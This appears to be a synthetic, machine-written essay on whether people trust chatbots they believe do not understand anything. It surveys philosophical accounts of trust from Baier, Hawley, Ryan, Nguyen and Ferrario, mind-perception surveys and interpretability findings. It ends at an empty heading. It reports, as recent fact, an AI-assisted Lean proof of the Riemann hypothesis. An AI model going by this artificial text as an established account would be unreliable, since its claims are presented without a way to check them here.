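# Whether people trust helpful AI systems that do not truly understand, and how to measure that trust

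## What trust, reliance and understanding mean here

Psychologists, engineers and philosophers all study trust in artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the recent work concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are based on them. Many people use these chatbots for help while doubting that the chatbots understand anything. It isn't obvious whether such people trust the systems or only use them.

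A tenant whose landlord is keeping her deposit asks a chatbot for a letter, reads it once, tells a friend that the chatbot "doesn't really understand" any of this, and sends the letter. Sending it doesn't alone show that she trusts the chatbot. An observer would need to know whether she thought the letter was probably right or whether it was late and any letter would do. It would also help to know whether she looked up the legal deadline it mentions, and whether she would have sent it with ten times the money at stake.

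### Attitude, act and quality

Trust here means a person's willingness to be vulnerable to a system's errors because they expect it to do what they need and do it well. This attitude is separate from reliance, which means acting on the system's output, as the tenant may do whatever she thinks of the chatbot. Trustworthiness is how far the chatbot deserves trust for a given task, so it may be high for letters about deposits and low for tax returns.

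Any of these can occur without the others. The tenant relies on the chatbot without trusting it if she half expects a mistake but sends its letter anyway because writing one herself would take the evening. This convenience-driven reliance can look exactly like trust to an observer. She trusts the chatbot without relying on it if she thinks its letter is excellent but writes her own because her landlord knows how she writes. The chatbot may get deposit law right every time for a tenant who neither believes it nor uses it, or cite a nonexistent statute to a tenant who is confident in it.

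Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described these mismatches in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying too heavily on automation, and disuse is neglecting or switching off automation that would have helped, for instance after too many false alarms. With advice, the corresponding errors are overreliance, which is following wrong advice, and underreliance, which is rejecting correct advice.

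John Lee and Katrina See argued in *Trust in Automation* (2004) that trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, since workload and time pressure also affect it. They called trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, so that it is high where the system is reliable, low where it isn't, and changes when the reliability changes. A tenant with calibrated trust in an AI system that drafted her letter might leave the description of her complaint unchanged but look up the statute. One bad letter wouldn't prove her trust miscalibrated, because even a system that is right 95 times in 100 sometimes makes mistakes.

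None of these definitions mentions understanding. People trust adding machines with their accounts without supposing that the machines understand money. So the tenant's remark is compatible with trust. Whether it gives her a reason to trust less depends on what she means by it, and she could mean several different things.

### What "understanding" could mean

The best-known argument that computers understand nothing is the Chinese Room. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, directed it at programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The program correctly answers that he didn't eat it. Searle imagined doing the program's job by hand. He is locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching symbols to other symbols by shape. People outside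 pass in questions in Chinese, but he doesn't know they are questions. He follows the rules to pass back answers, and in time nobody outside can tell them from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

One objection is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including its rulebook and scratch paper, does understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* includes a thought experiment by the philosopher David Cole in which each neuron in an English speaker's brain is conscious. The neurons would find it implausible that together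 they produced an understanding of English, and they would be wrong. Likewise, the man's ignorance may be little evidence of whether the system understands.

If the tenant means understanding in Searle's sense, her doubt gives her no reason to expect a bad letter. Searle stipulated that the answers from the room were perfect, so a system could completely lack this kind of understanding and still get everything right.

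Other sceptics point to a lack of contact with the world. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, the philosopher Cheryl Chen notes that when someone says "It's raining," we assume they have felt rain and perhaps forgotten an umbrella. Genuine understanding, she says, requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not." Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, give the example of the word "tickle", which a person connects with a sensation and an LLM connects only with other words. They also cite a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense and 49% disagreed. Many later models also take in images, which somewhat weakens the text-only premise but does not give the models bodies.

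On this reading, the tenant's doubt matters somewhat in practice. The chatbot has never dealt with a landlord and might misjudge how one will react to an angry paragraph. But the doubt has little bearing on whether the chatbot has the statute right.

One can also define understanding by what a system can do, leaving experience aside. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, calls this functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and distinguishes it from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. Lin treats "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs do not understand anything" as two parts of the same misconception. In Lin's view, current models have substantial functional understanding within bounded domains but lack bodies and lasting learning from use. Lin would therefore ask which tasks a system performs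 reliably rather than whether it has a mind.

That makes the tenant's remark testable, which helps, but tests can mislead. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT, an early language model, scored close to humans on a test of argument comprehension. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped give away the answers. When they removed those cues, the model did little better than guess. Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette about a model that he and colleagues had trained on street directions in Manhattan. It gave accurate directions 99% of the time, but when the team tried to reconstruct a map of the city from its output, the map contained invented roads and leaps across Central Park.

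Cases like these are a reason to look inside the models. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect, and they find three levels of such connection in the inner workings of LLMs:

- **Concepts.** A model can link many descriptions of one thing to a single internal feature. Researchers found such a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the bridge in different languages and in pictures, and when they forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model declared that it was the bridge.
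- **The state of the world.** A small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello turned out to contain a representation of the board, which it had never seen. When researchers flipped a disc in that representation, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.
- **Principles.** Another small model learned addition on a loop of 113 numbers, like a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 gives 13. At first it memorised its training examples and failed on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums shot up to nearly 100%. Its weights now contained a general procedure, which treats each number as an angle and adds by rotating.

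This is good evidence that LLMs use more than word statistics. But they still use crude shortcuts alongside the principles. Claude 3.5 computes 36 + 59 by several rough methods at once, one of which puts the sum near 92 while another fixes the last digit as 5. Researchers have also found a circuit that handles the logic of syllogisms correctly, and other mechanisms that override it when the premises sound absurd. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" and conclude that it weakens the case for trust, because we can't tell even from broad success which sort of mechanism produced it.

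Others accept the findings but question how much they show. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same method for finding routes, so they agree on every question about those places. Given reports about a new network, only one can build a new map, and no test on the old map would have revealed this difference. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, borrow a thought experiment about a computer made of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. Someone who tracked every domino could report that a certain one stayed up because its neighbours did, but the explanation that matters is that the input, 641, is prime. Gupta and Pruthi argue that an internal model of the world is not enough for understanding, though they don't deny that AI models can understand.

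If the tenant has something like this in mind, her doubt is relevant to trust. A system that uses shortcuts to get ordinary deposit letters right may fail on an odd clause in her lease, with no change in tone to warn her. But a long record of good ordinary letters is still evidence that the system handles those well, however it produces them.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality*, a February 2026 review of the arguments, finds experts still deeply divided over whether these systems have conscious experience and whether their internal states are really about anything.

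### What the new proofs change

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. In the ironic title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), "stochastic parrots" is a 2021 phrase for systems that string words together without reference to meaning.

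A follower of Searle can accept every line of the proof and still deny that Claude understands it. Searle argued that correct output isn't enough for understanding, and a proof that a machine can check by form alone is rather close to what the man in his Chinese room produces. People who think understanding requires contact with the world can also keep their view, since numbers can't be perceived and mathematics is where lacking a body should matter least. But they then have to explain what human mathematicians have that Claude lacks.

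For people who judge understanding by performance, the proof is very strong evidence of understanding in mathematics, but not in tenancy law. People who judge it by internal structure would want to see the mechanism. Memory can't explain the proof, since there was no published proof to remember, but Lin points out that new results in formal fields can come from a model combined with a search and a checker, rather than from the model alone.

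There is also an old distinction between checking a proof and understanding it. Gupta and Pruthi quote Henri Poincaré, who thought most people want to know why the steps come in a particular order, not only that each is valid. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026), an essay on pure mathematics in the age of AI, likewise treats establishing a result and understanding why it holds as separate achievements. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and want proofs to give people insight as well as certainty. Their complaint is about what humans understand, so it is compatible with any view of what Claude understands.

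The mathematicians are in a similar position to the tenant. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to about 60,000 pages and has no readable paper to go with it. Yet the two organisations that checked it declared "full confidence" in the result. Aaronson bet on the day of the announcement that the result would stand, because nobody had yet had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, whereas several without one had failed. Neither the organisations nor Aaronson first settled whether Claude understands number theory. The tenant has no checking program, and unless she looks up the statute herself, she has much less evidence.

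### The order of the investigation

We can ask whether the tenant trusts her chatbot without first settling whether it understands, because her trust depends on what she believes about it.

Some philosophers hold that people can only rely on a machine, not trust it, so the investigation has to start by defining what counts as trust. It then has to find out what users believe about the system, since "it doesn't really understand" may be a considered view or just something people say. Their trust needs to be measured separately from that belief, and in more than one way. Questionnaires and polls reach many people, interviews and diaries help explain what those people meant, and observing behaviour shows what they do when the advice is wrong. Once researchers can measure both belief and trust, they can change the belief and measure whether trust changes, first with factual advice and then in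 conversations where feeling understood is part of the help.

Finally, people may rely on a system because it is convenient rather than because they trust it. A tenant who sends the letter without checking it may expect it to be right, or she may just be tired. To tell which, a researcher has to make checking easy and see whether she still skips it.

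## Deciding what counts as trusting a machine

Some definitions of trust determine whether the tenant trusts the chatbot before anyone asks her a question. If trust means believing that something cares about you, she can't trust a chatbot that she thinks understands nothing, whatever she does with its letters. If all reliance involves some trust, she trusts the chatbot as soon as she sends one. To learn anything from her answers, an investigator needs a definition that lets them show either that she trusts the chatbot or that she doesn't.

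### Reliance plus something extra

Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus an extra factor, but they disagree about what it is. Annette Baier, whose 1986 paper started the modern debate, looked for it in how people react when what they rely on fails. When an alarm clock breaks, its owner is disappointed but not betrayed. People can also rely on each other without trust. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, retells Baier's best-known example, Immanuel Kant, who took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours in Königsberg supposedly planned around it. Kant would not have betrayed them by staying in bed one day. Baier argued that the extra factor is goodwill. We trust people when we rely on them to act out of goodwill towards us, and we feel betrayed when we discover that they had none.

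The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes the problems with defining trust as optimism about another person's goodwill. We often trust strangers without supposing that they wish us well, and a con artist relies on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. People also sometimes find another person's trust a burden, which would be odd if trust were only optimism about their goodwill. In 1996 Karen Jones therefore added that we also expect the people we trust to be motivated by the thought that we are counting on them. She later dropped the goodwill requirement, because a definition of goodwill broad enough to include conscientiousness and similar motives would include almost any positive motive.

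In 2014, Katherine Hawley proposed an account of trust that leaves out motives. On her account, I trust you to do something if I believe you have a commitment to do it and I rely on you to meet it. In her example, a partner has come to rely on her to cook dinner every night but doesn't trust her to do it, because she never committed to cooking. Distrusting someone means believing they have a commitment and declining to rely on them to meet it. But people can also trust someone to act against a commitment. Andrew Kirton describes a shipwrecked sailor who trusted his navy rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, and who felt betrayed when they followed it.

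A chatbot fails Baier's and Jones's conditions unless it can have goodwill or care that someone is counting on it. Hawley's condition is easier to extend to machines. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, describes an adaptation in which a system's "contracts" are the functions it ought to perform, and it deserves trust if it keeps to them. The tenant might instead think that the company behind the chatbot has a commitment to her, but then she trusts the company, not the chatbot.

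### Ryan's argument that we can only rely on AI

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) responds to a European Commission expert group that wanted people to be able to trust AI technology itself as well as its makers. Ryan breaks trust into five components. The person who trusts has confidence in the other party, believes it is competent, and is vulnerable to its actions. The other party could betray them, and they expect it to be motivated by goodwill or a sense of obligation to them.

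AI can meet the first three conditions. A passenger in a self-driving car may be confident in it, think it drives well, and be completely vulnerable to its mistakes. Ryan argues that AI fails the other two because it feels nothing, so it can't care that people depend on it, and because it can't bear responsibility for what it does. Ryan wrote about systems built for limited tasks. Today's chatbots do far more, but their greater skill doesn't answer Ryan's argument, which is about feeling and responsibility.

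Some theories of trust need only the first three components. Ryan replies that these theories describe reliance rather than trust. For example, a sexist employer might treat his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. Staff who know this can predict his conduct quite accurately, so on a purely predictive theory they trust him, but most of us would say that they don't.

Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, reaches the same conclusion as Ryan by considering what trust is for. Telling a friend "I'm counting on you" gives the friend an extra reason to keep your secret, but trusting YouTube's algorithm doesn't improve its recommendations. Al therefore thinks we should trust, and blame, the developers and the institutions that use the system. Chatbots complicate this contrast a little, because typing "I'm counting on you" may change the reply. But Al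 could answer that a chatbot can change its output without treating the user's dependence as a reason.

These arguments may well be right about what AI deserves, and Ryan has a practical reason for making them: he fears that talk of trustworthy AI will let companies shift responsibility onto their products. But the arguments are much less useful for finding out what users do. Ryan accepts that people can place trust in AI, though he calls that trust misplaced. On this view, a user who believes that the chatbot cares about her can mistakenly trust it, while the tenant, who believes it understands nothing, can't trust it at all. A survey built on this definition would find that people who doubt the system's understanding trust it less, but only because of how it defined trust. The employer case shows that we want more than predictable behaviour from people, but it doesn't show what we want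 from machines.

### Trust as not asking

Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that people can rely on something without trusting it. A novice climber and an experienced one both rely on their ropes, and both know that modern ropes don't break in ordinary use. The novice still worries about the rope, while the experienced climber trusts it and never thinks about it. Novices can come to trust the rope by repeatedly jumping off the wall until falling bores them.

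On this view, trusting something to do a job means having an attitude of not questioning that it will. This attitude combines a disposition to accept immediately that the thing will do its job with a disposition to brush off doubts about accepting this. People trust a source of information on a subject when they accept its information on that subject without question, as they do with Google Search, a phone's calendar or their own memory. For example, Nguyen and Nguyen's spouse share an online shopping list, and whoever is in the shop buys what is on it without wondering who added what.

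Nguyen accepts Baier's test of betrayal and thinks objects can pass it. After an earthquake, people say the ground betrayed them. They had built its steadiness into how they walk and live, so its failure felt more like the failure of their own hands or memory than like bad luck. A collapsing bookshelf is merely annoying, because nobody had made it part of themselves. Nguyen offers this as a second form of trust, alongside trust in people.

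Nguyen gives the example of Esi, a memory researcher who studies how fallible memory is and doubts her own too. Yet she never questions her memory of what she had for breakfast or when her doctor's appointment is. Nguyen concludes that she trusts her memory, because someone can doubt a source in general and still accept each particular thing that comes from it. In the same way, the tenant can sincerely say that the chatbot doesn't really understand and still trust it.

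Users who check are harder to classify. If the tenant looks up one statute because its date seems odd, she still trusts the chatbot, because trust is a disposition that can survive an occasional check. If she checked the first twenty answers and then stopped, she trusts it now, because trust can grow out of earlier questioning. If she looks up every statute but never reconsiders the wording, she trusts the chatbot with the wording but not with the law.

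But suppose she looks up every statute, fully expecting each one to be right, and nearly always finds that it is. Most people would say she trusts the chatbot but checks. On Nguyen's account she seems not to trust it about statutes, which looks too strict, because people check more when more is at stake. Someone who thinks a chatbot is wrong one time in fifty may sensibly check a court filing but not a birthday message, while holding the same opinion of the chatbot in both cases. Nguyen could reply that people can check something routinely without questioning it, as a pilot can run through a checklist without wondering whether the aircraft is safe. That seems right, but it means an observer can't infer distrust from checking alone.

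Viehoff cites cases from the philosopher Gordon in which someone seems to trust a person while monitoring whether that person complies. If these are cases of trust, then trust doesn't require an unquestioning attitude. Kant's neighbours are a possible counterexample to the claim that such an attitude is enough for trust. Baier used their case to show reliance without trust, but on Nguyen's account they would trust Kant once they stopped wondering whether he would appear.

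### Trust as a matter of degree

Ferrario accounts for users who check a system by treating trust as a quantity, a property of reliance that can be higher or lower. Trust falls as the user devotes more resources to monitoring the system, and rises as the user expects to gain more from relying on it. That expected gain depends partly on how confident the user is that the system will succeed. A user who checks the system can therefore still trust it, but less than an equally confident user who doesn't check.

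Ferrario's example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to help read X-rays for signs of COVID-19. He accepts its correct readings and rejects its wrong ones, and so do his colleagues. But Bob also studies the system's documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions, and gets an engineer to build him an interface for inspecting the model, because "you can never be too sure." Bob and his colleagues rely on the system equally well, but Bob trusts it less. Even if his hospital required some of those checks, his trust could still rise as his confidence grew.

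Ferrario expects critics to complain that this leaves out the emotional and moral sides of trust, and replies that those expectations come from dealings with people, so anyone who applies them to machines has to justify doing so. Ferrario also concedes that no one has yet tested the model systematically. A bigger problem for the tenant is that, on this account, "whenever there is reliance, there is also trust", so she can't use the chatbot without trusting it, whereas Ryan's definition rules out her trust in advance. Ferrario's account would also give a higher score to a user who skips checks to save effort than to an equally confident user who makes them.

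Viehoff argues that a narrow concept of trust, reserved for agents, and a wide one that includes objects both work well enough if everyone knows which is in use. Problems arise when people mix them, for example by saying that they trust a chatbot in the wide sense and then expecting it to have their interests at heart. The narrow concept also has a drawback that its defenders tend to overlook. If machines aren't the sort of thing we can trust, it is harder to say that we distrust them, which users often need to do.

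### Willingness to be vulnerable

Psychologists mostly use the definition of trust within organisations that Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman gave in 1995. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions because one expects them to act in a particular way. The definition doesn't require the other party to have any particular motive. The tenant's belief that the chatbot understands nothing therefore doesn't settle whether she trusts it, which makes this definition the best starting point for studying sceptical users.

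Psychologists who use this definition also add a step before trust, which they call perceived trustworthiness. For the tenant, this is the judgement that the chatbot writes good letters, and that judgement may be mistaken. Perceived trustworthiness tends to lead to trust, and trust to reliance, but a person who trusts the chatbot may not rely on it when the stakes are high. Everett and colleagues also describe a study across several cultures in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much in response to AI advice as to human advice.

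Philosophers may object that this still isn't trust. Everett and colleagues answer that whether people treat AI as a proper object of trust is a separate question from whether it is one. They cite participants who found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Ordinary speech can't refute Ryan, but it suggests that users will understand an investigator who asks whether they trust an AI.

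A difficulty remains with the grounds for trust. In the 1995 model, people judge another party's ability, benevolence and integrity. The tenant can easily say whether a chatbot is able. Asked about its integrity, she may refuse to answer, or answer about the company. McKnight, Carter and colleagues (2011), in *Trust in a specific technology*, therefore developed definitions and measures for trust in the technology itself. Their approach replaces each human quality with one that a machine can have without a mind:

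- **Functionality** takes the place of ability or competence. The system has the features that the task needs.
- **Helpfulness** takes the place of benevolence. The system gives users adequate help when they need it.
- **Reliability** takes the place of integrity. The system works consistently and doesn't fail unexpectedly.

Researchers had used both sets of trust beliefs with some success, so it was unclear when to use each. Tripp, McKnight and Lankton, in *Degrees of Humanness in Technology*, proposed that the choice depends on how human the technology seems, and compared Facebook, a recommendation program and the database software Microsoft Access, in descending order of humanness. Lankton, McKnight and Tripp (2015), in *Technology, Humanness, and Trust*, then studied two technologies that differed in humanness. Trust beliefs had stronger effects on the measured outcomes when the set used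 matched how human the technology was. In a second study, the technologies also differed in social presence, roughly the sense that someone is there, and in how much they supported social interaction.

This is useful evidence about prediction, but it predates ChatGPT and doesn't show which set captures what trust is. The human-like set might fit the tenant because a chatbot converses like a person, but the system-like set might fit her better because she doesn't believe that anyone is there. Lankton and colleagues compared technologies, and their result doesn't settle which set applies when a technology seems human but its user thinks it isn't.

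The safest course is to ask both sets of questions and keep the scores separate. A user can reasonably rate a chatbot high on reliability and low on benevolence, and averaging the two scores would hide the pattern that researchers studying sceptical users are looking for. Dropping the human-like questions would also be risky. Everett and colleagues report that people strongly distrust autonomous weapons largely because they see them as less moral, even though such weapons could be more efficient than soldiers.

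The same tenant can therefore count as trusting or not trusting, depending on the definition:

| Definition of trust | Can a user who thinks the system understands nothing trust it? | What would show trust | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on goodwill, or on the other party caring that you count on it (Baier, Jones) | No, though she can trust the people behind it | She believes that it cares about her, and feels betrayed when it fails | Questions about its motives; interviews after a failure |
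| Reliance on a commitment (Hawley) | Only if something without understanding can have commitments; otherwise she trusts the company | She believes that it has a commitment to do the task and will meet it | Questions about who owes her what |
| Confidence, competence and vulnerability, plus possible betrayal and a suitable motive (Ryan) | No, she can only rely on it | Nothing she does with its output would be enough | Questions about its feelings and responsibility |
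| An unquestioning attitude (Nguyen) | Yes | She accepts particular answers without wondering about them | Records of checking, with diaries or thinking aloud to show why she checks |
| A measurable property of reliance (Ferrario) | Yes, to some degree whenever she relies on it | She monitors it little and is confident in it | Time and effort spent on checking, with ratings of confidence |
| Willingness to be vulnerable (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman) | Yes, if she expects it to do the task well | She lets something that matters depend on it because of that expectation | Questions about willingness and expectation; choices with real stakes |
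| The same willingness, based on functionality, helpfulness and reliability (McKnight and colleagues) | Yes | She believes that it has the right features, helps when needed and works consistently | Questionnaires about the system's qualities |

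## Finding out whether users think the system understands

When the tenant tells a friend that her chatbot "doesn't really understand," she may mean that it feels nothing, or that it doesn't know what a deposit is. She may also just not want to sound gullible. To learn whether doubters trust the system, a researcher first has to find out who the doubters are and what they doubt.

### Rating a mind one capacity at a time

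Psychologists usually ask people to rate a system on many separate mental capacities, rather than asking whether it has a mind. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, 2007) made this method popular. In its online survey, more than 2,000 people compared pairs of characters, judging, for example, which was more able to feel pain. The survey covered 18 such capacities and 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a robot. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups ratings that rise and fall together and combines each group into one score.

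They found two groups of mental capacities. Experience included hunger, fear, pain and consciousness, while agency included memory, planning, communication and thought. God scored high on agency and low on experience, and the baby scored low on agency and high on experience. The robot scored fairly low on agency and very low on experience. Later researchers applied the scales to robots in more detail. For example, *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* uses them to examine whether the mind people see in a robot affects how responsible they hold it.

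In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) applied the method to LLMs as part of an experiment on advice. Their 410 participants rated 20 mental states, and a technique similar to factor analysis again produced two groups. One was experience, which included happiness, hope and relief. The researchers called the other intelligence, and it included memory, deciding, communication and knowing. The average rating was 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience. People who thought the system was conscious mostly also gave it high experience ratings, and the link with intelligence was weaker.

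The two groups resemble those from 2007 but come from a different comparison. In 2007, capacities were grouped together if the same characters were rated highly on both. In 2025, all the participants rated an LLM, so capacities were grouped together if the same people rated both highly. Someone's intelligence score may therefore partly reflect how generous they are with the scale. The two groups also account for only about 64% of the variation in the ratings, so people's views differ in ways that the two scores don't capture.

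The results also depend on which mental capacities people are asked to rate. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found that 529 people rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots on thinking, though not above adults. On experience, they rated it below everything except robots. But in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities and placed the AI systems between inanimate objects and ants on agency. These findings probably conflict less than they seem to, because the second study defined agency as planning and acting. People can think a chatbot knows a lot without thinking it plans or acts much, since it waits for a prompt.

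### Where understanding falls

We can't tell from these scores whether the tenant thinks her chatbot understands. Understanding may belong with experience if it is what Searle thought the man in the Chinese room lacked, but it belongs with intelligence if it is Lin's functional understanding. Two tenants could both give the chatbot 80 for knowing and 0 for happiness, even if one thinks it grasps what a deposit is and the other thinks it "knows" deposit law only in the sense that an encyclopedia contains it.

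The obvious remedy is to ask users directly whether the system understands, but researchers seldom do, and when they do, they may average the answer with answers to other questions. The Sentience Institute, which runs a series of US surveys on attitudes to AI, has an index of how much mind people see in LLMs. The index averages an item labelled "understanding" with others such as self-awareness, self-control and friendliness, so a respondent who thinks the model is friendly but understands nothing gets a middling score.

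Research on robots offers a better model. *A Robot Is Not Worth Another* describes a questionnaire for children that scores five kinds of mental state separately: perceiving, feeling emotions, wanting and intending, imagining, and knowing. *Development and validation of the Attribution of Mental States Questionnaire (AMS-Q)* tested a version for adults. People attributed the most mental states overall to humans but the most sensory ones to dogs, which makes sense given dogs' keen sense of smell. So respondents were thinking about each kind of state, not just marking how much they liked the creature. *Portraying large language models as machines tools or companions* (2025), a video experiment, also separates capacities of the mind, heart and body, and people attributed mind capacities to LLMs the most and body capacities the least.

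### What people say they believe

In an early and much-quoted study published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked 300 people in the US whether ChatGPT could be conscious. Two-thirds attributed some degree of consciousness to it, according to the University of Waterloo. The more people used ChatGPT, the more they attributed consciousness to it. Colombatto concluded that for most of the public, "AI consciousness is already a reality".

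That is too strong, because "some degree" includes people who gave ChatGPT barely more than the lowest rating on the scale. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, asked a nationally representative sample of US adults more directly in 2023, and only one in five thought that any existing AI was sentient. The gap between two-thirds and one-fifth probably comes more from differences in the questions than from differences in the people surveyed. The link with use is also hard to interpret, since using ChatGPT may make it seem conscious, but people who find it lifelike may also use it more.

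Neither study was mainly about understanding. A survey of 500 US adults who had used LLMs came closer in January 2025. Imagining the Digital Future's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025) asked them whether the model they used most "acts like it" understands them:

| The model acts like it... | Much of the time | Some of the time | A small amount of the time | Not at all | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
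| understands you | 13% | 27% | 30% | 19% | 11% |
| shows the capacity to think and reason | 14% | 25% | 31% | 18% | 13% |
| makes moral judgments about right and wrong | 7% | 18% | 17% | 33% | 24% |

A headline could truthfully say that 70% of users find that their chatbot acts as if it understands them, or that only 13% find this much of the time. But even someone who is sure that chatbots understand nothing could say yes, because the question is only about how the chatbot acts, and Searle's man also acts as if he understands Chinese. The question is also about understanding *you*, which users may take to mean sympathising with them or just getting their request right. In the same survey, 49% said that the LLMs they used were smarter than themselves, and some of those people may well think that a machine can be smart without understanding anything.

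Pollsters have also asked how people think chatbots work. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an independent analysis of their data, reports what respondents thought a chatbot does when someone asks it a question:

- 45% said that it looks up the exact answer in a database.
- 28% said that it guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it has learned.
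- 21% said that it follows a script of prewritten responses.
- 6% said that a person in the background writes the answer.

Regular users did no better, with 44% choosing the database and 27% choosing guessing the next words. The analysis treats the second answer as correct and raises the concern that people who believe the database answer will trust chatbots too much. That is plausible, but the poll didn't test it.

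The database answer is the most interesting one here. Someone who gives it probably thinks that the chatbot understands nothing, since a database doesn't either, but has a good reason to expect correct answers. Someone who says that the chatbot guesses words may also deny that it understands, but has a reason to expect mistakes. If an investigator grouped both as doubters and compared their trust with everyone else's, the higher trust of the first and the lower trust of the second could cancel out.

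The poll has weaknesses. The four answers add up to 100%, so no one was recorded as not knowing. Blind guessing would have given each answer 25%, which could account for most of the 28% but not the 45%. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so a user who has watched one do this has reason to say that it looks things up. And guessing the next word describes what a model produces more than how it produces it. Beckmann and Queloz showed that a model can predict words partly by using general principles.

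None of these surveys included a question about whether the system understands what it writes, so they don't show how many people find chatbots helpful but believe the chatbots understand nothing. The surveys also predate the mathematical proofs of 2026, which may have changed some people's views.

### Saying one thing and doing another

Even a perfect question would only measure what people say. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for keywords, swapped "my" for "your", and turned the result into a question or comment. If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on." Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, began typing to it and after a few exchanges asked him to leave the room.

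Weizenbaum was disturbed that a simple program could have such an effect on people. But his secretary's request for privacy is weak evidence that she thought ELIZA understood her. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, and she may not have wanted her employer to read over her shoulder.

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, researchers at Stanford University, studied such behaviour systematically and published the results in *The Media Equation* (1996). In one experiment, people took a lesson from a computer and then rated its performance. They gave higher ratings when they answered on the same computer than when they used a different one, much as people are kinder about a teacher to the teacher's face. Yet participants in this line of research denied that they would ever be polite to a computer. Nass and Youngme Moon argued in 2000 that the participants were applying social habits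 without thinking, rather than acting on a hidden belief that computers have feelings.

The mismatch also appears with robots. Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022), in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, reviewed 155 studies and found that what people say about a robot's mind often conflicts with what their non-verbal behaviour suggests. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) describes how the same could happen with chatbots. A user might sincerely deny that a chatbot is conscious but feel guilty after insulting it, or be quicker to pair chatbots with consciousness in a timed sorting test. Existing studies of whether people think AI is conscious rely entirely on self-report, so they would miss this conflict.

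*The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) offers an evolutionary explanation, which is that our brains treat fluent replies as a sign that someone is there because, until recently, only living creatures could hold a fluent conversation. Macrine predicts that telling users a system has no mind won't remove this impression, and that more fluent systems will strengthen it. These are predictions, not results, and Macrine says it would count against them if, for example, people attributed less agency to LLMs the longer they used them. Stone found that describing ChatGPT in human or computational terms in a news story made no difference to how people rated its mind. That fits Macrine's view, but a single news story may be too weak to change anyone's opinion.

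I don't think the evidence supports the view that people's behaviour reveals what they really believe and that their words hide it.

 

People can have habits such as saying "please" to a system without believing that it understands them. They may also talk about a system's thoughts simply to predict what it will do, as when the tenant says that the chatbot "thinks" she wants a formal letter. Researchers often claim that people can attribute mental states to robots without believing that those states exist, though *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) argues that it isn't clear how they could. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* notes that many people interviewed in the US and India spoke of what chatbots "know" or "understand" because they had no clear vocabulary for what chatbots do.

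A user's denial that a chatbot understands can also mislead. Political psychologists have found that some people answer survey questions to express a loyalty or a mood, regardless of what they believe. Similarly, a user who is angry with AI companies may say that chatbots understand nothing in order to express that anger. The tenant may also have no settled belief, and lean towards one answer while chatting and the other while talking to her friend.

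### A procedure for the investigator

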